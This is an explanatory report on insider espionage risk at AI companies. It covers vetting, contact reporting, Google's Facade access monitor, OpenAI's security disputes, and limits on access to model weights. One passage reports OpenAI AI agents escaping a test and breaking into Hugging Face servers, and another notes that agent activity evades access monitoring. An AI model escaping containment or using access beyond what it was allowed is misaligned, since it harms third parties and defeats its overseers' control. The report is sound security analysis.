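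Intrusion is harder to measure in money. Employees who disclose their debts, medical treatment and relationships have to trust the company to keep the answers safe, and a file of everyone's weaknesses would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. Gekker and colleagues, who support stronger vetting, accept that too much of it can slow research and make a company less attractive to talented people. Most of the burden of vetting would fall on immigrants, because they have the most foreign ties to explain.

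### Screening by nationality

About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites. The figure includes people who have since become American citizens. In a separate count, 38 per cent of the researchers who published at the leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Any rule that treats foreigners, or Chinese people in particular, as suspects therefore affects a large part of the field.

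#### The case for it

Intelligence services choose targets by nationality and family ties. Yanjun Xu generally picked experts with connections to China. A government can put pressure on relatives who live within its reach, and Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. CSIS's list also includes many private Chinese citizens, though that is to be expected in a list of Chinese espionage. Screening by nationality is also practical, because an employer can check a passport, whereas an employee would hide contact with a foreign intelligence service.

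Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, and the company may need a licence for it. No general exception covers Chinese nationals. The government's policy is to refuse licences for sharing military technical data with them, so a company may have to keep some employees away from tests that could lead a model to produce weapons information.

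#### The case against it

Suppose that 1,000 of the company's 5,000 employees come from one country, and that four of the five recruits are among them. These assumptions favor nationality screening, and they make a person from that country 16 times as likely as a colleague from elsewhere to be a recruited insider. But 996 of the 1,000 are innocent. If the company excluded all 1,000, it would lose a fifth of its staff to remove four people, and the foreign service would turn to the other 4,000 and find some willing. All 209 spies in Herbig's database were American citizens, and Clayton Lonetree and David Slater had served in the American armed forces.

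In June 2026, Anthropic's foreign employees briefly lost access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department had told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them. Just Security reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at all American companies, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

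The best evidence on longer-term effects comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It was supposed to catch economic spies, but prosecutors also charged academics with failing to declare links to China. In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and only a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though some others were still awaiting trial or were out of reach abroad.

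Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities towards the end of the programme. Seventy-two per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and many who had thought about leaving may never do so. Publication records also show more scientists of Chinese descent moving abroad after 2018, but the pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities could explain part of that. Company vetting is also milder than federal prosecution. Still, the survey gives strong reason to worry about how people react when they believe their ancestry makes them suspects.

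For an AI company, a departure of this kind is also a security loss. A researcher who joins a Chinese competitor because an American employer no longer trusts them takes along years of know-how. This is legal, and no intelligence officer has to recruit them.

#### What the law allows

American law forbids the crudest forms of nationality screening. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, except in jobs with a formal national security requirement. Immigration law protects refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents from employers who simply prefer citizens. Export rules do not override this protection, because they do not count these groups as foreign persons. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of using export checks to demand unnecessary documents from permanent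 residents.

Government vetters work under a similar restriction. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, forbid unlawful discrimination and tie the level of risk to the position a person will hold. One of the main sets of arms-export rules also offers companies a model. Under these rules, nationality alone does not bar anyone, and in certain cases foreign employees can have access if their employer screens them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business interests or continuing dealings with a government's agents.

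Screening for relationships rather than nationality seems the better approach for AI companies, because relationships are what make an employee vulnerable. It would flag an American with a secret business partner in Beijing and clear a Chinese researcher who has no such ties. But people who grew up in China have more friends and relatives there, and travel there more, than people who grew up in the United States, so they will face more questions and account for more of the false positives. A company can limit this unfairness by reserving the deepest reviews for the few jobs that justify them, and by letting people see and answer whatever it holds against them.

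## Training, contact reporting and monitoring of staff

Vetting would probably miss Lena's friendship with Daniel, so her company depends on Lena recognising what he is doing and reporting it, or on its computers recording her doing something unusual.

### Briefings on honey traps

OpenAI warns its staff that spies may target them, including through sexual approaches, according to *Presse* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting from October 2026, describes an example from the briefings in which Russian intelligence sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, and later tried other women and then men, to see who would give in.

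Staff at leading AI companies also have to use laptop privacy screens on public transport and wipe their whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them. They learn to be careful about wearing clothes with the company's name on them. These habits take little effort, and they protect algorithmic secrets that are short enough to write on a whiteboard.

The stranger at the hotel door in the champagne story is easy to recognise as a threat. Other approaches looked like ordinary professional offers. Yanjun Xu's service invited an engineer to give a lecture, and Dickson Yeo offered people consulting work. An employee who remembers only the champagne story might be less wary of someone who offers a speaker's fee. OpenAI may well cover such approaches too, but it has not published the briefings or any measure of what staff do differently afterwards.

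### What the phishing trials measured

Studies of security training involving thousands of employees have mostly tested it against phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to make someone click a link or give up a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to one of several kinds of training or to none. Employees in the training groups who clicked a simulated phishing link immediately saw a lesson on phishing.

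The trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained ones. Staff who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people spent less than a minute on the lesson. Those who completed an interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later message, but people who finish a lesson may already be more careful.

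The wording of the message affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while about 31 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

A second trial, with 12,511 participants at an American financial technology firm, gave similar results. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found that training had no significant effect on how often people clicked on phishing messages or reported them. The click rate rose from 7 per cent for easily recognised messages to 15 per cent for difficult ones.

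These results transfer only partly to Lena. A person can click on a link in a second while distracted, whereas Lena has months to think about Daniel and may remember a spy story better than a web page about suspicious links. But a phishing message usually contains a flaw that a trained reader can find, such as a false sender's address, while Daniel's friendship may contain nothing wrong until he asks for something. The finding about wording probably transfers best, because a recruiter who has spent months getting to know Lena can choose an offer that suits her much more precisely than the holiday-policy message suited hospital staff.

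A company therefore shouldn't count on a yearly briefing to make staff resist recruitment. The briefing might still be worth holding if it gives them the name of someone to call and a credible promise about what will happen when they do.

### Reporting a contact before it becomes a secret

A blackmailer has less power over an employee who would be punished more lightly for confessing than for being exposed. Suppose Lena tells Daniel something confidential over dinner and he later threatens to inform her employer. If the company would dismiss her for the slip but only reprimand her if she reported it first, she can escape the threat by confessing. If it would dismiss her either way, she gains nothing by confessing and may as well do what Daniel asks. John Vassall likewise had nothing to gain by confessing when the KGB showed him its photographs.

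Disclosure has to come early and carry little penalty for the employee. It works best before the recruiter has obtained anything serious, because no sensible company can promise to overlook the theft of its model weights. Promising leniency for minor slips also weakens the form of extortion RAND describes, which starts with a step that looks harmless.

Reports also help when nobody is being blackmailed. Daniel's invitation to coffee means little by itself, but is more concerning if four of Lena's colleagues have met the same adviser and he asked all of them about the same project. Only someone who receives all the reports can notice that pattern.

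A company might gain more from getting staff to report approaches than from training them to resist, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose again that a service approaches 20 employees, each with a one-in-twenty chance of agreeing. Training that cut this chance by a tenth would lower the probability that at least one person agrees from 64 to 60 per cent. If each of the 20 had even a one-in-ten chance of reporting the approach, the company would have an 88 per cent chance of hearing about it. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that employees decide independently and that they recognise an approach as worth reporting, which is difficult.

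#### The American government's rules

The American government has required contact reports for decades. Its current rules, Security Executive Agent Directive 3, took effect in June 2017 and apply to people who hold a security clearance or a sensitive post. They must report any unofficial contact with someone they know or suspect to be working for a foreign intelligence service, and any attempt to exploit or blackmail them or elicit information from them. They must also report a continuing association with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy, but not a chat with a foreign tourist. After the first report, they have to update it only if the relationship changes significantly.

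The directive also covers unofficial foreign travel, which people normally have to get approved in advance, and foreign housemates who stay for more than 30 days. It requires people to report certain behaviour by colleagues, such as unexplained wealth or a refusal to follow security rules. Anyone who fails to report can lose their clearance.

Copying these rules would work badly at an AI company. The SL5 draft would have staff in its middle tier and above report foreign contacts, but a researcher who grew up in Shanghai or Paris may have dozens of affectionate relationships with foreign nationals, and a list of them would tell the security team little. The rule could also miss Daniel, who might be American or claim to be. Yeo, for example, used the name of an American consulting firm.

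Reporting rules would be more useful if they were based on a contact's behaviour rather than nationality. A company could ask staff to report any outsider who repeatedly shows interest in unpublished work, offers money for an easy task, suggests moving to a private messaging app or wants the friendship kept quiet. These criteria would apply equally to a researcher from Ohio and one from Beijing, and would catch some recruiters who conceal their nationality.

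#### Why people stay silent

The GE engineer did not tell his employer about the invitation to Nanjing, although the invitation itself was not shameful. People in his position may think an approach too trivial to mention, or fear that the company will refuse permission. Others are fond of the person who approached them and don't want to accuse a friend. Someone who has already revealed too much has another reason to stay silent.

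Banning relationships can make it harder for staff to report them. Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the US embassy in Moscow, could not have reported his affair with Violetta Seina without admitting that he had disobeyed orders. Allowing such relationships but requiring guards to disclose them would have had its own risks, because the KGB controlled much of the embassy's local staff. An AI company can't forbid its employees to date people in San Francisco, and it would be unreasonable to forbid them to date outsiders who ask about AI, so it has less to lose than the embassy did by making disclosure easy.

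*Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security researchers, found that government staff were willing to report colleagues' conduct if it had an obvious connection to national security. They were much less willing to report drinking, debts or marital trouble, which they saw as private and too common to mean much. Their reluctance was understandable, since many people with such troubles never spy. A company that wants useful reports could ask staff to report copied files and secretive outside work, and offer help with personal problems through someone who does not investigate staff.

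### How Google's Facade scores unusual access

If Lena says nothing, her company may still notice what she does on its systems. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it monitors for insider risk, and it has hired people from American intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, as Constantin reported. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has explained how its monitoring works. Google has been much more open about Facade, a system it has used since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system ranks staff activity for human analysts to examine.

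Older monitoring systems often count things, such as how many files a person downloads in a day. They may catch somebody who copies an entire archive but miss someone who opens the one document that matters. Facade scores each act of access separately, in these steps:

1. **Describe the file.** Facade ignores the file's contents and looks at who has opened it before, giving more weight to people who opened it often. It treats database tables and internal websites in the same way.
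2. **Describe the person.** The system uses the person's type of job, roughly how long they have worked at Google, and their closest colleagues. It works out who these are from shared meetings, reviews of each other's code, managers and budgets.
3. **Compare the two.** One neural network turns the description of the person into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the file. The further apart the two lists are, by a standard geometric measure called cosine distance, the more suspicious the access.
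4. **Drop shared oddities.** If several people with similar colleagues open similar files at about the same time, there is usually a business reason, so Facade discards those events.
5. **Add up a week.** The system groups a person's similar actions, takes the highest score from each group and adds these together. Opening the same odd file 50 times therefore counts for little more than opening it once, while several different kinds of odd access raise the total.

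Google has few recorded attacks on which to train the two networks, and the next thief may behave differently from the last, so Kantchelian and colleagues made their own examples. They assumed that nearly all the activity in a year of access records was innocent, and paired real people with files that somebody else had opened. If Alice opened a budget and Bob opened a chip design, one invented pair is Alice and the chip design. The networks learn to place the person and file close together in real pairs and far apart in invented ones, using ten invented pairs for every real one.

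In theory, a system trained in this way ranks events by a quantity that statisticians call *lift*:

lift = P(file and person together) ÷ [P(file) × P(person)]

P stands for probability, and "person" here means someone with a given job and set of colleagues. A lift of 1 means that such a person opens the file as often as chance would predict, and a low lift is suspicious. Suppose one in 10,000 of all file openings at a company involves a certain chip design. The figure is one in 100 among chip designers, which gives a lift of 100, and one in a million among people with jobs like Lena's, which gives a lift of 0.01. Lena's access would therefore stand out and a chip designer's would not, even though the file is equally rare in the company's records in both cases. People with unusual jobs also avoid suspicion as long as they do what is normal for that job.

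#### Fifteen volunteers

To test Facade, Google asked 15 employees to behave like spies for two weeks. Most were software engineers, and all were interested in security. They used their own accounts to look for sensitive information outside their normal work, and chose among four targets: a media platform, an unreleased device, security research and AI research. The AI research target included unpublished papers, source code and model weights. They took nothing out of the company. Investigators later matched 980 recorded events to the exercise and checked how high Facade had ranked them among all other activity at Google.

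Kantchelian and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 0.01 per cent for finding attackers, and as low as 0.0003 per cent for single events. At the lower rate, an analyst who started with the most suspicious event and worked down the list would reach the first one caused by an attacker after checking three in every million. Google records about 10 billion events a year after removing duplicates, so the analyst would still have to check about 80 a day. Finding activity against most of the four targets would have taken thousands of checks a day.

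For that reason, Google's researchers also ranked people instead of events. If analysts had examined the ten highest-ranked people each day, they would have found three or four of the 15 volunteers. Ten people is less than 0.01 per cent of Google's workforce of more than 100,000. The result assumes that analysts would recognise every attacker they examined.

Even at these rates, almost all checks would be false positives, because real cases are rare. Ten checks a day come to 3,650 a year. If 20 employees a year behaved like the volunteers and Facade found a quarter of them, one check in 730 would find a real case. The other 729 would take some of an analyst's time, but an analyst who finds an ordinary explanation in the access records need not accuse anyone. A false positive from Facade is therefore much less harmful than one from a polygraph, provided that the company treats a high score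 only as a reason to look at the records.

### What an access monitor misses

Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect malicious actions that look like everyday work, so it is unsuitable for catching an employee who opens sensitive files relevant to their own job. Google relies on other defences for that. The volunteers were told to look outside their normal work, so the test measured what Facade does best. A competent handler would instead ask Lena only for things she opens every week.

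Linwei Ding may have benefited from this gap. Facade had been running for about four years when he began copying documents about the data centres he worked on. It also would not have detected him pasting their contents into a notes application, because it scores only who opens a file.

Access monitoring cannot detect an employee explaining a training method to a friend or partner over dinner, because the employee already knows the method and doesn't need to open any files. Monitoring is therefore better suited to protecting weights, which someone has to reach through a computer, than to protecting algorithmic secrets. Even for weights, it helps less with the few people whose work involves handling them.

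Other records can fill some of the gaps. In the recorder case at OpenAI, Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly used the company's internal AI tool to find out which officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Monitoring questions to the tool might have flagged this, although an engineer with family in Saudi Arabia could also have asked out of curiosity about the visit.

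AI agents create a newer problem, because Facade describes people by their colleagues and so does not work for software that acts by itself. Kantchelian and colleagues call this an open question. When an engineer's agents read thousands of files a day for legitimate work, a company has to decide whether it is measuring the engineer's behaviour or the agents', and Lena could hide a request made on Daniel's behalf among her other instructions to her agents.

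### Stress, performance and support

Monitoring also affects the thousands of people who are not spying. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people in total. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that monitoring raised stress whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

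Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) analyzed 70 samples in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior* and reached similar conclusions. They report correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
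| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules or slacking | 0.09 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences in stress between people. The link with counterproductive behaviour suggests that monitoring may not deter wrongdoing, but employers may also monitor more closely where people already misbehave. Most of this research concerns employers who measure output, for instance by recording calls or counting keystrokes. People may mind checks for theft less than having their breaks timed, or they may mind them more because the checks imply distrust.

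Google has limited Facade in line with the finding about invasiveness. It does not use data from personal accounts, general web browsing or meetings that staff have marked private. Google explains the method to its employees and checks that certain categories of staff don't appear too often in the results. This check matters for a company that wants to avoid nationality screening, because a system that uses only data on who works with whom could still single out a team of mostly Chinese researchers.

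Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University think that companies rely too heavily on constraint and punishment. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), they examined three things that might make employees less inclined to harm their employer: interest in the job, good relations with colleagues, and *perceived organisational support*, the belief that the organisation values its staff and cares about their welfare. In their survey of organisations with insider-threat programmes, perceived support had the clearest connection with fewer incidents.

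The survey was small, and it could not show whether treating staff generously reduces incidents or whether having few incidents makes it easier to be generous. Still, the first explanation fits Lena's case, since Daniel got his chance because her manager took credit for her work. A company that dealt fairly with her complaint would remove that opening without having to know about Daniel, and it would have good reasons to deal with the complaint even if no spies were interested in her.

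Support and monitoring can conflict. Employees are unlikely to report a foolish friendship to a security team they see mainly as the office that watches them and gets people dismissed. Two long-running arguments about OpenAI show how hard it is for a company to both protect its secrets and keep its employees' trust.

### Years of complaints about lax security at OpenAI

Former OpenAI employees have complained that the company did too little to protect its secrets. A Reuters investigation from November 2026, carried by AsiaOne, was based on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said staff began raising concerns before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and took those concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

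Their most specific complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and in Slack, a messaging service. The company replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access rules and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

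One breach gave the critics some support. In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The hacker took details about the design of its AI technologies, but apparently no training data, algorithms, results or customer data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* reported that employees worried that if a private individual could get in, a foreign government could too.

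Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, says he wrote a memo about OpenAI's security, which he considered terrible, and shared it with the board after a serious incident. He says the company reprimanded him for going to the board and then looked for a reason to dismiss him. OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner says the material he shared contained nothing confidential. The blogger thezvi summarised Aschenbrenner's claims in *OpenAI #8* and warned that they were only one side of the story.

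OpenAI has since introduced stricter information controls and more thorough staff vetting, and it sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. In August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, one of Reuters' sources said.

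The complaints are credible because several people made them independently and some details are specific, but the sources are mostly anonymous and may have left on bad terms. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, attributed the delay to competition so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". By contrast, City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* argued that tighter controls could stifle the collaboration that AI research depends on and add to suspicion of staff of Asian descent.

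### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the time OpenAI found the recorder, it dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Nobody has publicly accused any of the three of spying. The dispute is about what staff may tell people outside the company, which a company must also decide when it writes rules against espionage.

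Much of it concerns METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. METR published its report in late August. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had refused any information to METR or to Redwood, another outside group, and why it had supplied data for only a limited period.

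OpenAI said it dismissed the three after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Fortune, without giving details, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, as Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

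The researchers gave their own account in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Each described a different reason for the dismissal:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Wang**, a programme manager, says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.
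- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

The three also deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about how hard the model might be to monitor. In their letter, they warned that the dismissals might give OpenAI an excuse to end its work with METR or limit what outside auditors can see.

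Outsiders cannot tell who is right or how serious any violations were, because OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three allegedly mishandled. It may have good reasons for this, such as employees' privacy or the sensitivity of the material. The researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct favourably, and someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make AI safer. But OpenAI also has an interest in describing a disagreement as a breach of trust.

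An insider-risk team would find it hard to monitor people in these jobs, because the records look much the same whether a researcher sends internal data to an approved auditor, a journalist or someone like Daniel. If Wang's account is accurate, her case also involved an ordinary security failure, since she kept access that she no longer needed and had asked to have removed.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the people who wrote the letter worry the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety. No survey has measured this, but staff at AI companies had raised a similar worry before. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that 13 current and former employees of the two companies signed a public letter in 2024, which argued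 that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies.

If staff have become more afraid, contact reporting will suffer along with safety research. Someone in Lena's position who had seen a security guard escort a colleague out, with no written reason, would hesitate to admit that she had told a friend too much. A company could reduce that fear by giving people written reasons when it dismisses them for mishandling information and by letting someone outside the security team review the decision. It could also state in advance what staff may share with auditors, and send reports of suspicious contacts to an office that cannot dismiss anyone.

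## Limiting what one recruited employee can take

Even if vetting, training and monitoring all miss Lena's friendship with Daniel, her company can arrange its work so that she has little to give him if she agrees to help. It can decide how many people can reach the weights, whose approval they need, how fast data can leave and which projects each person knows about. These measures don't require the company to identify or suspect anyone, and they apply equally to a recruited insider and to a hacker with a stolen password.

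### Fewer people with access

Suppose that each person who can copy the weights has a 0.2 per cent chance of becoming a recruited insider in any one year. This figure is an assumption, because nobody knows the real one. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people is recruited within the year is

1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ

For 500 people this comes to 63 per cent, and for 50 people about 10 per cent. Over five years, the figure for 50 people rises to 39 per cent, so even a short list leaves a substantial risk.

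The calculation also assumes that an intelligence service tries no harder when the list is short. If extra attention to the remaining 50 raised each person's yearly risk tenfold, to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one recruit would be 64 per cent, and the company would have gained nothing on this measure. Each person's risk would probably rise by less than that, because the service would first have to find out who the 50 are, and the company could vet them more carefully.

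At SL3, RAND allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through software that restricts what comes out, at most 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to copy them. If each person again has an assumed 0.2 per cent chance of being recruited in a year, the chance of at least one recruit is 18 per cent in a group of 100 and 4 per cent in a group of 20.

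Everyone else, including Lena, would use the model through software that never lets them read out the file. This software needs careful design, because if a function returns even one weight per call, somebody could write a program that calls it a trillion times and copies the whole file.

### Two-person authorisation

Two-person authorisation requires at least two people to approve a sensitive action. Suppose each of two approvers has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to help a thief. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both would help is 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000. But if the second has a 20 per cent chance of following once the first has agreed, the chance that both would help is 0.2 per cent, or one in 500. That is a fifth of the risk with a single approver, but 20 times the risk with independent decisions. The 1 and 20 per cent figures are assumptions.

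There is good reason to expect the second person to go along with the first. About a third of the recruited American spies in Herbig's dataset were recruited by friends or relatives, and an insider knows which colleagues have debts or grievances. The second person may not realise anything is wrong. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google while Ding was in China, and a busy engineer might just as easily approve a trusted colleague's request without reading it.

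The company can also assign the second approver itself, so that Lena can't choose who it is. If she could pick from ten colleagues, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of agreeing, there would be a nearly 10 per cent chance that at least one would help, though she would have to find that person without alarming the other nine. The American government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Their SL5 draft also requires one approver of any operation on the weights to come from the most heavily vetted tier of staff. The company could enforce two-person approval cryptographically by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

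At SL3, RAND recommends that two people approve changes to sensitive code. It also recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each authorised copy of the full weights. SL4 adds a waiting period of at least about 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the software that controls access to the weights. Otherwise, a thief who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. The approval rule also fails if the system has an emergency override, as many software tools do.

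### Egress limits and isolated systems

An egress limit caps how fast or how much data can leave a protected system. Suppose a thief has found a way to send out a model's weights, which fill two terabytes. At 100 megabytes a second, the transfer takes about six hours, so the thief could start in the evening and finish before colleagues arrive. A limit of one megabyte a second would stretch the transfer to 23 days, during which somebody may notice or the connection may fail.

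But a thief might not need the whole file. RAND advises companies to assume that thieves will keep only four bits of each weight, because models compressed this way still work reasonably well. In some designs, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The table assumes that the original model uses 16 bits per weight.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 100 MB a second | Time at 1 MB a second |
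|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| A copy at four bits per weight | 500 gigabytes | 83 minutes | 6 days |
| A quarter of the compressed copy | 125 gigabytes | 21 minutes | 35 hours |
| 50,000 lines of training code | about 2 megabytes | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds |
| A one-page description of a method | about 3 kilobytes | under a millisecond | 3 milliseconds |

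RAND's limits are therefore much lower than one megabyte a second. At SL4, hardware such as a deliberately slow cable limits the data that can leave in a year to a small fraction of the weights' size, for example 5 per cent. For the two-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes, so the full file would take 20 years to move out and the compressed copy would take five. A recruited administrator also can't remove a hardware limit by changing a setting.

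RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The size of the service helps explain the dispute. Suppose a million customers each receive 1,000 words a day from the model, at six bytes a word. The answers total six gigabytes a day, which would use up the yearly allowance in 17 days. The company could spread its customers over several protected copies, each with its own allowance, or accept a looser cap. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the weights are much larger than the output the company needs. They suggest saving capacity by removing the model's written reasoning before sending out its answers.

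At SL5 the most sensitive work moves to a network with no outside connection. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave it by any route, including discs and paper. For a two-terabyte model this is looser than 5 per cent a year, but a company at SL5 must also keep to the SL4 limits. Any storage device that leaves should hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, which in this example is 20 gigabytes, roughly the capacity of an optical disc. A thief would therefore need 100 discs to carry out the full file.

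Thiergart and colleagues place the weights in "weight enclaves", separate networks inside an already isolated one. Two authorised people must be present in the surrounding rooms at all times. Each enclave stays in one building and has no network link to enclaves elsewhere, so a company that trains a single model across several data centres might have to carry encrypted drives between them. They concede in the draft that this could make such training infeasible.

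| | SL3 | SL4 adds | SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Up to 100 run code with restricted output, 50 work on an isolated network, 20 make copies | No individual or pair can physically reach the weights without further approval | Nobody works with the system alone |
| Approval | Two people for sensitive code; several for a full copy | About 24 hours' wait for changes to access software | Several people review whatever leaves the isolated network |
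| Data leaving | For people who run their own code, perhaps 1% of the weights' size a year | A hardware cap on all connections, perhaps 5% a year | 50 GB a month by all routes together |
| Isolation | A few central stores on dedicated machines | A physically separate system, with no phones or laptops nearby | No outside connections except those the public service needs |

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. To do so, a company would have to serve customers from hardware that can run a model but cannot release its weights, and RAND knew of nobody who had built such hardware.

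### What the companies do now

AI companies publish too little about their security for outsiders to assign them a level with confidence. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker said that none of this was public, so the estimate is an informed guess.

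OpenAI has received the most press attention. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reported that the company was using "tenting", a system in which only people admitted to a project may see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI applied tenting to o1, a model it developed in 2024. It also installed fingerprint scanners at sensitive laboratories, cut parts of its infrastructure off from outside networks, and blocked internet connections from internal systems unless someone had approved them. Constantin reported that by November 2026 its offices had physical "tented spaces", turnstiles, and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. If the former staff who complained about its shared code repository are right, OpenAI tightly restricted access to some projects but did little to restrict access between many others.

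Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced two-person authorisation for access to its weights and preliminary egress limits on the systems that hold them. The security standard it was applying was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders who already had access to those systems, and a recruited engineer might be one. In 2026 Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses access controls, but Constantin's account gives no details. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though neither company necessarily follows it or endorses all of it.

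Google has described how it monitors access to files, but has said less about who can copy its weights. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover insiders. Nevo was describing a policy from early 2025, and Google may have set a higher target since. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, Constantin reported. This restricts access by other employees, but does not stop people who work in the building from talking to friends.

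### Secrets that fit in a conversation

The last two rows of the table of transfer times show why egress limits do little to protect algorithmic secrets. A cable slow enough to delay the transfer of two terabytes for years would still transmit a page of text at once. Lena could also remember the page and repeat it to Daniel without any data leaving the company's systems. Two-person authorisation has the same weakness, because she could tell him without a colleague's approval.

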